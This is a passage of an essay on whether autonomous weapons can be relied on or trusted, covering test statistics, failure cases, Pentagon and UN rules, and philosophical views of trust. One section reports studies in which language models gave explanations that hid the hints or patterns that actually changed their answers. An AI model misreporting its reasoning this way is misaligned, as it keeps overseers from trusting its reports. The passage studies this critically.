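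The philosopher Nathan Wood makes a similar argument about weapons in general. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he gives the example of a rifle tested only for how often it jams. It will jam less in a laboratory than in a forest, and less in a forest than in a sandy desert, and a sandstorm can make a dependable rifle undependable within the hour. Reliability also depends on the user, since a marine who clears the sand from the breech and knows the rifle well may get better results in the desert than a novice gets indoors. Wood concludes that we should ask only whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when a particular person uses it. He doubts that reliability can support a blanket verdict on autonomous weapons.

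His second example is the anti-radiation missile, which destroys radars and jammers. It generally locks onto the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are operating, it may well destroy the civilian one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour. The missile has worked as it always does, and the fault lies with the person who used it in an unsuitable place.

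This is a sensible way to think about the missile, but it could excuse too much. A weapon's defenders could explain away every bad strike as negligent use, just as Machiavelli could explain away every loyal mercenary captain. The remedy is to write down the weapon's limits before anyone uses it. If trained crews then keep breaking those limits because they are too complicated or too hard to follow at night, the weapon is unreliable with those crews, which is what counts by Wood's own standard.

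Wood also holds that a weapon must be predictable to be reliable, and that predictability depends on who is predicting, since a dog's owner can foresee behavior that would surprise a stranger. An engineer who knows the gun's faults can keep it out of situations where it fails, but his knowledge doesn't change what the gun does once it is on the road. Reliability also doesn't require anyone to foresee each case. Everyone knows how often a die will come up six, though nobody can predict a single roll.

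### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose engineers run the gun through *n* trials and it never fails. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a gun with a small fault could have been lucky. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

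(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the gun fails no more than about 1 percent of the time. If forty vehicles a day use the village road, a 1 percent failure rate means a wrong decision every two and a half days on average. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is about two years of traffic on that road.

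The test is also hard for good weapons to pass. A gun that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. If it fails once, the engineers need about 47,000 trials in total to reach the same bound. A gun would need a failure rate ten times lower than the standard to have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing the original test.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and use vehicles like those the gun will meet. Driving the same pickup past it 30,000 times in dry weather would mostly repeat one test. A simulator can easily produce many varied cases, but then the bound applies only to the failure rate in the simulator.

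Nobody tests a human guard in 30,000 trials either. A commander who has seen a guard make sensible decisions about fifty vehicles assumes that he will also make a sensible decision about a slightly different one. This assumption is riskier with a machine, because its mistakes may not resemble a person's, and a change too small for the guard to notice may cause one.

### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

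Even an accurate machine can be wrong about most of the people it flags as fighters. Suppose that 1,000 people live around the village and 20 of them are fighters. A classifier, software that sorts what sensors detect into categories, is right about 95 percent of the fighters and 95 percent of the civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 5 percent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, 72 percent are civilians.

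When civilians vastly outnumber fighters, software that mistakes even a small share of civilians for fighters can make more of these errors than there are fighters to find. In a front-line trench where 900 of 1,000 people are fighters, nearly everyone the same software identifies as a fighter would be one.

| Setting, with 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
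|---|---|---|---|
| Village, 20 fighters, software 95% right on both groups | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Village, 20 fighters, software 99.8% right on civilians | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| Trench, 900 fighters, software 95% right on both groups | 855 | 5 | 99% |

This is a numerical version of Wood's argument about environments. It also has legal consequences, because Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a flag from this software in the village leaves a great deal of doubt.

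A second check helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If another sensor, also 95 percent accurate, examines the 68 people, about 18 fighters and two or three civilians remain. But running the same image through the same software again would add nothing.

The calculation applies equally to a human guard who guesses from a person's face and clothes. Armies usually reduce the problem by ordering the guard to fire on anyone who attacks, rather than on anyone who belongs to the armed group, because most people who shoot at a guard post are fighters. A machine could follow the same rule. The pickup remains difficult because nobody in it is shooting, and if it carries a bomb, the attack will become obvious only when it is too late.

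### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

Suppose an army has 100 guard posts that all face the same difficult situation one night. If soldiers guard the posts, each has a 1 percent chance of shooting the wrong person, independently of the others. If 100 identical machines guard them, there is a 1 percent chance that the night's conditions trigger a shared fault and every machine shoots the wrong person, and a 99 percent chance that none does.

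| | 100 soldiers | 100 identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrongful shootings | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The average is the same, but only the machines are at all likely to cause a disaster. When one fault makes many copies fail together, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Scharre (2016) warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that such a failure could lead to "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. A programming error could cause this, but so could an enemy who hacks the weapons or discovers some behaviour that provokes them all.

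Experience would be a poor guide to this danger. Over ten such nights, the soldiers would almost certainly shoot someone wrongly, while the machines would have a 90 percent chance of a perfect record. A government comparing the two would probably conclude that the machines were safer. The rule of three is also misleading here, because a hundred copies that pass the same test on the same morning provide only one trial of any fault they share.

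Both halves of the example are exaggerated. Soldiers share training, orders and rumours, and on Makin one engineer's shout started men firing at empty trees. Machines also have individual faults, such as a dirty lens. And copying has a benefit, because engineers who find a fault in one machine can correct it in all of them, whereas each new soldier has to learn for himself.

An army could buy guns with software from several companies so that they don't all fail at once, but this would help less than if the programs failed independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software for the same imaginary missile-defence problem and ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very good, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, apparently because different people find the same things difficult.

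How much damage a fault does also depends on how quickly someone can stop the weapon. Scharre distinguishes weapons that wait for approval before each attack, weapons that attack unless a supervisor intervenes, and weapons that nobody can stop in time. In the worst case, the last kind continues until it runs out of ammunition. Supervision can keep a weapon from repeating a mistake many times, but it does not always prevent the first one. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 even though crews were supervising them.

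### From the test range to the battlefield

A weapon that has passed its tests may still fail in conditions the testers left out. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A Patriot battery there never fired at it. A tiny rounding error in the battery's timekeeping grew the longer its computer ran. The Army had expected crews to move a battery and restart it every few hours, but this one had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

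In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that even careful engineering cannot fully assure reliability in operations, because the parts of a complex weapon interact in unforeseen ways and battles produce situations that nobody planned for. They also call AI systems brittle, meaning that a system may do one task superbly and fail at a slightly different one. More than half of the studies are position papers, not measurements, and all date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how brittle current software is. But unforeseen interactions and situations remain a problem even when software improves, because armies give better software harder tasks.

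The enemy also chooses some of the conditions. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre retells a story about U.S. Marines who spent six days helping engineers train a system to detect people. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. A human guard would have immediately noticed two Marines giggling under a cardboard box, but he might have missed other things that the system would have detected.

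Jamming can quickly make a weapon unreliable. Daniel Patt, a defence technology analyst, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jammers, the rate was 6 percent. The shell does not select its own targets, but the same problem applies to weapons that do. Even a test with excellent jammers may not show how a weapon will perform after the enemy adapts.

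Software changes cause a different problem, because the tests were of the old version. This was part of what went wrong at Dhahran. According to the mathematician Robert Skeel, programmers had earlier given the Patriot a more accurate way of converting time, but had used it in only some of the places that needed it. As a result, the errors in two readings, which had largely cancelled out before the change, no longer did. Engineers should repeat their tests after every update, but if they need 30,000 trials and the enemy changes his jamming every six weeks, they will have to choose between testing the weapon thoroughly and keeping it up to date.

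### Would a machine without fear behave better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. That is the standard he sets for them, and he doesn't expect them to be perfect. He cites, among other evidence of how soldiers behave, the 2006 survey in which American troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians.

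Part of the argument is that a machine has no fear, anger or wish for revenge to cloud its judgement. People under stress also tend to see what they expect and discard evidence against it, and Arkin thinks engineers could build machines without this weakness. He adds that machines can combine information from many sensors faster than people can. A machine working alongside soldiers might also record abuses that soldiers would not report.

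Arkin's best point is that a machine does not have to protect itself. A guard who waits to be sure about the pickup may die if it carries a bomb, and the law can hardly expect him to ignore that risk. An army can accept the loss of a gun, so it could set the gun to hold fire until the pickup reached the barrier or someone inside it opened fire.

At the village post this advantage is real but limited. If the bomb is meant for the post and nobody is sleeping there, waiting risks only the gun, but if it is meant for the market half a kilometre further on, waiting endangers the villagers. The army may also be unwilling to sacrifice an expensive gun to spare a stranger's pickup. And a machine would lack pity as well as fear and anger, while some soldiers hold their fire out of pity when the rules would have let them shoot.

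Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a part of the weapon's software that checks each proposed shot against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks any shot that breaks them. But Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn such law into software have mostly failed, and they found no practical way to reproduce the judgement of whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The governor also depends on the classifier, so if the classifier has labelled a woman in labour as a fighter, the rule against shooting civilians will not protect her.

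Wood wants to compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, and objects to comparing a machine's reliability with a soldier's. Besides its weapon, a robot rifleman needs at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and someone to keep it loaded, and probably people to transport it. Their training and how quickly they deal with jamming affect how the robot performs. They can also be tired, frightened or angry, and the robot will still follow their orders. The day after an ambush, for example, a furious officer might tell it to fire at any vehicle that fails to stop within two seconds.

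This weakens Arkin's argument without refuting it. An officer who chooses the settings in the afternoon is not yet facing the pickup and has time to ask someone else to check them. The gun can also keep a record of what he chose. But a bad setting affects every vehicle that night, while a frightened guard may calm down after the first one. No army is known to have tested which matters more. One could do so by equipping some guard posts with guns and their crews and similar posts with riflemen, then recording what happened to every vehicle.

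### The record in Ukraine and in American tests

Most of Ukraine's small attack drones send pictures to a pilot, who steers them by radio. The link often breaks on the final approach, when the drone flies low or comes near a jammer. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that automation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

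These are round estimates from an active war, not the results of a controlled trial, but such a large improvement is believable because the broken link was the main cause of failure. The pilot has already chosen the target, however, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. An 80 percent hit rate shows that the software can follow a tank after a person has pointed it out, but the village commander wants to know how often software would pick a tractor if it chose the target itself.

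There are more figures for air defence. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026. But against Russia's faster, jet-powered drones, the rate in September was only 55 percent, even after improving, according to Zoria (2026) in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. These rates cover air defence in general, much of which people operate by hand, so they are not hit rates for autonomous weapons.

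A single interception rate depends heavily on the target. If the defences stop 94 percent of slow drones and 55 percent of jets, and one drone in ten is a jet, the overall rate is 90 percent. If Russia raises the share of jets to four in ten, the rate falls to 78 percent, even though the defences work as well as before against each type. Zoria reports that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on building more jets. The defences also depend on their communications, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes interruptions to the Starlink satellite network as a threat to the recent gains.

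Ukraine also has more automated interceptor drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Ukraine announced that an AI-guided interceptor had destroyed a jet-powered Geran-5 in a head-on strike. Hitting such a fast target head-on is notable, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many interceptors missed. Targets are also relatively easy to tell apart in the sky, because there are few civilians there.

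Evidence about weapons that choose among targets on the ground is much thinner. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the talks in November 2026 said armies had used drones that can strike independently, but only in select instances. Nobody outside an army can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many drones it launched, in what conditions, and what the ones that missed their targets hit instead.

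Journalists have made some failures public. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two of the U.S. Navy's robot boats collided during a test off California, after one stalled and the other hit it and ran over its deck. That November, The Wall Street Journal described an earlier Navy exercise in which more than a dozen boats using software from the American company Anduril stopped accepting commands and sat motionless. The Journal also reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

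Anduril has a point about the tests, since they are meant to find faults before a war, and it is better for a boat to stop when something goes wrong than to keep going. But many machines did fail together in the exercise. The Altius also shows why tests at home are not enough, because in Ukraine the drones faced an enemy trying to bring them down. We can't learn from these reports how often such weapons fail, because journalists are more likely to hear about a collision than an uneventful voyage. The good news from Ukraine is biased the other way, since most of it comes from manufacturers and ministries.

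### Who has to test, and how well?

The most detailed public rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic tests before a weapon enters service. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask a person what to do.

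Several provisions deal with the gap between tests and battle. The definition of failure includes jamming, decoys, human error and unforeseen situations, so a developer cannot claim that a drone that chased a decoy worked properly. After a software change, testers must make sure that critical safety features still work. The armed services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. These provisions agree with Wood, as does the requirement to train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do.

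Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The exceptions include weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, if a person supervises them and they target only equipment. A sentry gun that fires at people would need approval. A supervised gun that fires only at vehicles rushing a staffed guard post might arguably be exempt, even though the vehicles have people in them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

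The directive sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. It uses the terms "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels", and the department's research chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. This is reasonable because a missile interceptor at sea and a gun on a village road should not have to meet the same threshold. But the villagers cannot find out whether "acceptable" means one wrongful shooting in a hundred vehicles or one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that a weapon meets the second standard takes a hundred times as much testing.

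These duties may already have changed. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the deadline was 90 days, with a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing. He had some reason to worry, because Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half in 2025. Regular revision is reasonable in itself, since a directive that goes a decade without an update can fall behind an enemy's methods.

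Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Wood takes this to include a duty to test weapons adequately. The article does not mention tests, but a state can hardly decide whether a weapon can distinguish fighters from civilians without finding out how often it does. States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive also requires legal reviews.

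The UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 added no standard of reliability. The participating states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reports, and did not commit to binding rules. The closest they have come to a rule on testing is a set of non-binding principles from 2019, under which the design, testing and deployment of such weapons should include risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Neither the principles nor the new agreement sets a numerical standard of reliability, so a government that deploys a sentry gun can decide for itself how many wrongful shootings it will accept.

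## Can an autonomous weapon be trusted, or only relied upon?

Suppose the sentry gun on the village road has passed every test its government could afford. The commander can rely on it in the conditions the tests covered. The soldiers sleeping behind it may want more, because eventually something will happen that nobody tested for. According to most philosophical accounts of trust, the gun is not the kind of thing that can be trusted, but writers on military robots disagree about how much this matters and whether soldiers and villagers could do without trust.

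### Why more autonomy could mean less trust

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, make the best-known case that soldiers will struggle to trust autonomous weapons. They have in mind a more capable machine than the sentry gun. It chooses its own targets, but it also responds to changes in its surroundings and makes plans that go beyond its immediate task. In their slides on the same subject, Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, argue roughly as follows:

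1. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. A rifle has to work predictably in known conditions, and the explanation of why it fires is purely mechanical.
2. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and no training covers everything. They have to understand why their comrades act as they do.
3. An autonomous weapon of this kind is like neither a rifle nor a comrade. It may do something new even in familiar conditions, and it has no human beliefs or desires that would help soldiers make sense of what it does.
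4. More autonomy makes the weapon harder to predict without making its reasons any clearer.
5. More autonomy therefore brings less trust, at least in the near future.

Roff and Danks call this result paradoxical. An army gives a machine more autonomy in order to depend on it for more, but its soldiers then have less reason to depend on it.

The fourth step conflates two kinds of unpredictability. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it would move through the room or what it would classify as hostile. Only the second uncertainty need worry him much. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur, even though hardly anyone can predict its next move. Likewise, a commander could accept a robot that takes a surprising route, provided he knows it will not shoot a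 man with his hands up. The difficulty is that nobody has a definition of "hostile" as exact as the definition of winning in chess.

Thick trust also requires less than many philosophers mean by trust. A commander may understand a guard who works only for money well enough to expect him to act sensibly in most new situations, as long as he is paid, without trusting him in Baier's sense. Soldiers might therefore have thick trust in a machine that has no goodwill, if they understood its objective and how it recognised a target.

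Roff and Danks suggest three ways to build this trust, and think an army may need all of them. It could give each weapon a specialist handler, as it does with dogs. It could train the weapon alongside the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. And it could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands what they are and how to use them. A British defence training card, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, connects their argument to rules that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, which require qualified staff, understandable systems and continuous monitoring. The card does not mention handlers, and although its measures may help an engineer understand the weapon, the soldiers who sleep behind it may never meet that engineer.

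### Can a machine tell anyone why it acted?

An obvious way to find out why a machine did something is to have it produce an explanation, an approach engineers call explainable AI. They hope a good explanation can substitute for inspecting the machine's inner workings, which are often too complicated for anyone to follow. Wood cautions that an explanation helps only if the user has reason to believe it, and he thinks a system that gives misleading explanations may deserve less trust than one that gives none.

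Experiments on language models support his caution. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models began to favour the first option, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern, and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, slipping hints into the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

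Another Anthropic team looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the network combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Presumably it had learned this explanation from human text but learned to add in some other way.

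All of these models are now out of date, and written reasoning is sometimes more informative. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models had much more trouble concealing what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. But a fluent explanation is still poor evidence by itself. Ratings of a model's character have the same problem. Perry, in *Trust But Verify*, a paper for the U.S. Air Force, proposes judging language models for military use by their character, competence and control, using published tests of ethics and truthfulness, among other things. He finds that no model is perfect but that some suit a given mission better than others. Such tests are useful for comparing how models behave, but they don't show why a model gave the ethical answer, so they are weak evidence of what it would do on a mission unlike the tests.

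The sentry gun's software might mark the parts of the picture that led it to classify the pickup as a threat, though it probably wouldn't write anything. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making such maps. When they replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, erasing its training, some methods still produced nearly the same maps. A commander could learn something about the picture from one of those maps, but very little about how the gun had classified it.

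Better methods can find a real fault. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered that an image classifier was recognising horses partly by a photographer's tag that appeared in many of the horse pictures it had learned from. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the software classified the car as a horse. The Soviet trainers whose dogs ran toward the smell of diesel had made much the same mistake. They didn't know why their dogs behaved as they did on the training ground, and this mattered only once the dogs faced different tanks.

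People are not very good at explaining themselves either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as the reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. So soldiers' thick trust in one another cannot rest mainly on accurate accounts of their own motives. They have watched each other for months, and each can use his or her own mind as a guide to the others' because they are much alike. Soldiers have no such guide to the gun, but its engineers can show it the same pickup a thousand times, changing only the headlights, the speed or the driver's hat, and see what makes it fire. Nobody can test a guard this way. The testing takes a lot of work and may miss combinations of causes, but it reveals more than asking for an explanation.

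### Depending on a dog

Armies already use agents they do not completely understand, such as dogs. A dog cannot explain itself, and nobody holds it morally responsible, yet soldiers follow one through a doorway because of what it has smelled. In *Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, the American naval officer Matthew Hipple points out that a war dog fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it can select and engage a target once its handler has released it. Armies have used dogs in this way since at least 600 BC, when King Alyattes set his strongest dogs on invaders in Anatolia. Hipple argues that people control a machine far more completely than a dog, because engineers decide how lethal the machine is and build in its fail-safes, whereas training a dog is difficult, has to start again with each animal, and may give way to instinct at the worst moment.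 He concludes that if we can live with dogs, we should not be afraid of the machines.

He is right about a missile that follows fixed rules. He is less convincing about software that has learned from examples, because the engineers who chose the examples may not know exactly what it learned from them. His comparison also leaves out how much damage a dog and a weapon can each do. A dog that mistakes a villager for an attacker may maul him before the handler pulls it off, while a machine gun can kill everyone in the pickup within seconds. It would be reasonable to depend on the dog and demand much more from the gun, even if the gun made fewer mistakes.

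Dogs also give more warning. A handler who sees the dog's ears go back or its pace change can often tell that something is wrong before the dog does anything. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and have bred them to pay attention to us. The handler also knows what the dog wants, which may be a rubber ball or his approval. He therefore has part of the "why" that Roff and Danks think soldiers need, which brings his dependence on the dog closer to trust than his dependence on a rifle. The villagers have no such bond with the dog, which has no particular goodwill toward them.

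### Handlers for machines

Wood takes the dog as a model for how people should work with AI systems that nobody fully understands. He prefers it to the comparison some writers make with child soldiers, because he thinks children in war are too unpredictable for that comparison to be fair, and the abuse involved in recruiting them colours the whole discussion. He also prefers it to the centaur, the half-human, half-horse creature of myth, which others use to describe a person and a machine working as one. In his view, the centaur image hides the fact that the machine may do something its human partner never intended, whereas a handler always keeps in mind that a dog may do so.

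Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. A tank commander can sense that something is wrong with his vehicle without being able to say what. Wood concedes that familiarity doesn't automatically make someone good at predicting, and that a handler also needs some technical knowledge.

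His handler would therefore start working with the machine long before it reached the village. She would help train it, find out what data it was trained on, and try to trick or break it to find its limits. Two Labradors may both fetch on command, but one trained for hunting will charge over any obstacle, while a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. A handler who had watched the training would know which kind she had. At the post she would decide whether conditions were safe enough to let the gun operate, and she would be responsible for the result. After a failure she would work with the technicians and have a say in any retraining. Wood compares buying a finished system to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger.

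He admits that the comparison breaks down in several places:

- Software can run on many connected weapons at once, so one mistake may spread in a way that a dog's cannot.
- Dogs fail from fear or excitement, and machines from programming errors, jamming or bad data. A dog's mistake often belongs to one particular moment, while a machine's may point to a flaw that will show up again.
- A dog can be sincere with its handler, and it is unclear how a machine could be.
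- Armies want machines they can afford to lose, but handlers grow attached. Wood cites a report of an American bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

Wood suggests limiting attachment by pairing each handler with the software, which technicians would load into a vehicle before each mission. The handler could then lose the vehicle without losing her partner. But an update might change the software enough that she no longer knew it, even though the vehicle looked the same.

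Besides updates, the rarity of mistakes is a reason to doubt that handlers will develop good instincts about machines. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust an expert's gut feelings when the expert works in a fairly regular environment and has had plenty of chances to learn from mistakes. A dog handler gets many chances because dogs make small errors in practice every day. Suppose the gun makes one wrong decision in 1,000 vehicles and forty vehicles use the road each day. Its handler will see a mistake about every 25 days. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 10,000, she will see one about every 250 days, and may finish her posting without seeing any. Improving the gun therefore gives her fewer chances to learn how it fails. Trying to break it in training gives her more examples, but only of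 failures that she and her colleagues could imagine.

Familiarity can also mislead. In a 2011 experiment, Lisa Lit and colleagues told 18 dog handlers that some rooms might contain drugs or explosives, and that red paper would mark some of the hiding places. The handlers then searched the rooms with their detection dogs. The rooms contained no drugs or explosives, but the handlers reported alerts in 123 of 144 searches, more often where they saw the paper. The dogs may have picked up on their handlers' expectations, or the handlers may have seen alerts that never happened. In either case, a close bond did not stop the handler's beliefs from affecting the result. A handler who expects an attack on the village might likewise accept the gun's classification of the pickup too easily.

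Wood's proposal has a clear advantage over leaving responsibility vague, because everyone knows in advance who has to decide whether to "take off the leash". But it may also put blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the gun fires within half a second because its maker introduced a flaw in last week's update, the handler has little chance to prevent it. Wood gives her a say in repairs partly for this reason. She would also need the authority to keep the gun switched off after an update until she had retested it, and a commander short of guards might not want to give her that authority.

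Wood finally recommends that handlers regard the machine as a teammate, whether or not it is an agent, because people who think of it as a tool may forget that it can surprise them. Yet he also wants them to remember that it isn't an agent and that they may have to sacrifice it. Good handlers could probably do both, as people do with dangerous machinery they are fond of. But training handlers to expect surprises would achieve most of what he wants without asking them to pretend the machine is a teammate.

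### What villagers need from a force

A handler can get to know an autonomous weapon, but villagers encounter it only as a threat. Simpson argued in 2011 that a robot army would lose many modern wars for this reason. In a counter-insurgency, fighters hide among civilians, and the army depends on those civilians to identify them. Someone who tells a patrol where a bomb is buried may be killed if the army fails to protect her. Simpson therefore thinks that reliance is not enough, and that an army needs the population's trust, in the normative sense he takes from Hollis, to win such a war.

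Simpson argues that in the most important cases, people trust someone because they think he has good character, meaning that he cares about the right things and has the sense to act on them when nobody has told him what to do. Robots only follow rules, and rules produce perverse results in situations their writers did not foresee, so villagers could not rationally trust them. If engineers ever built a robot that could act from good character, people would form relationships with it and hold it responsible for what it did. It would then matter morally in much the way a soldier does, so an army would have no better reason to send it to die than to send a soldier.

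A critic of Simpson replied in 2019 that villagers seldom have evidence that even human soldiers have good character. Officers watch soldiers and courts can punish them, so a soldier who behaves well may simply be obeying. The villagers may also have different values from a foreign army. Simpson has argued elsewhere that people can rely on an institution to vouch for its members, but the villagers would then need grounds for trusting the institution. According to the critic, trust often doesn't require evidence of good character. A customer trusts her regular mechanic because repairing her car properly is part of his role, and she would feel let down if he did it badly, whatever she thinks of his character. Villagers might likewise trust a force that reliably did what a protecting force ought to do.

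This account is close to Hawley's and describes trust in soldiers fairly well, but it fits robots less well. The mechanic can recognise that his customer is counting on him and that he owes her a decent repair, but the gun can't recognise anything of the kind. The critic accepts that, for now, people may only be relying on such machines, but also cites evidence that people respond socially to very simple ones. Owners have become emotionally attached to robot vacuum cleaners, and in the 1960s users confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions. If appearances are enough to create trust, people could come to trust robots that have no particular abilities. But an army that gained the villagers' trust in this way would not have learned how to deserve it, and the villagers might be less forgiving after the first wrongful shooting.

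The critic's answer to Simpson's dilemma is better. Moral importance may come in degrees, and a robot that was loyal within one limited role might matter less than a human being with a full moral life. Dogs seem to have this intermediate status. Most people think a war dog's death matters, but they also think it right to send the dog into a building before a soldier. People could likewise have some reason to trust a machine and still prefer losing it to losing a soldier.

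### Can an expendable force show commitment?

Simpson also argues that a government that sends robots risks nobody's life and can leave whenever it likes, so villagers have reason to doubt that it will stay. During the Cold War, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and promises, made a similar point about the small American garrison in West Berlin. It could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but its soldiers could die, and Schelling thought their deaths would make it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Losing sentry guns would not commit a government in the same way. Simpson welcomes this limitation, because he thinks the human toll of war helps to keep it a last resort.

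Deaths can also drive an army out. The United States withdrew its Marines from Beirut in early 1984, a few months after a bombing killed 241 American servicemen. It left Somalia in 1994, after 18 soldiers died in the battle of Mogadishu the previous October. The critic argues that a force without casualties faces less pressure at home to leave, so villagers might reasonably expect robots to stay longer. They might also resent a government that had accurate machines and sent them frightened teenagers instead. How they interpret the choice between soldiers and robots depends on what they believe about robots and the government, and neither Simpson nor the critic has evidence of what villagers think.

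If Simpson is right, the argument should also count against hired soldiers. Dead contractors do a government less political harm than dead soldiers. Villagers who knew this might conclude that their government had chosen a force it could lose without much political harm. The government can also leave more quietly, by letting the contract expire.

Losing contractors can still put a government under political pressure. In March 2004, insurgents in Fallujah killed four Blackwater guards, and a crowd hung two of the bodies from a bridge. Within days, American Marines attacked the city. Pictures had made the deaths very public, and the victims were Americans. A government would probably feel less pressure if the dead were foreign guards from a poor country and its voters never heard their names, as with the Latin American veterans whom the Emirates hired for Yemen.

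Hired guards can also show a commitment of their own. A guard who eats in the village and stands on the road shares some of the villagers' danger, and a man hired from the next valley may have a sister in the village. The villagers could then trust him while doubting the government that pays him. With a sentry gun, nobody at the post shares their risk, so they have only the government to trust. The government could reassure them by stationing the handler and her family in the village, but that would give up much of the safety it bought the gun to provide.

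### Is it a category mistake to trust a machine?

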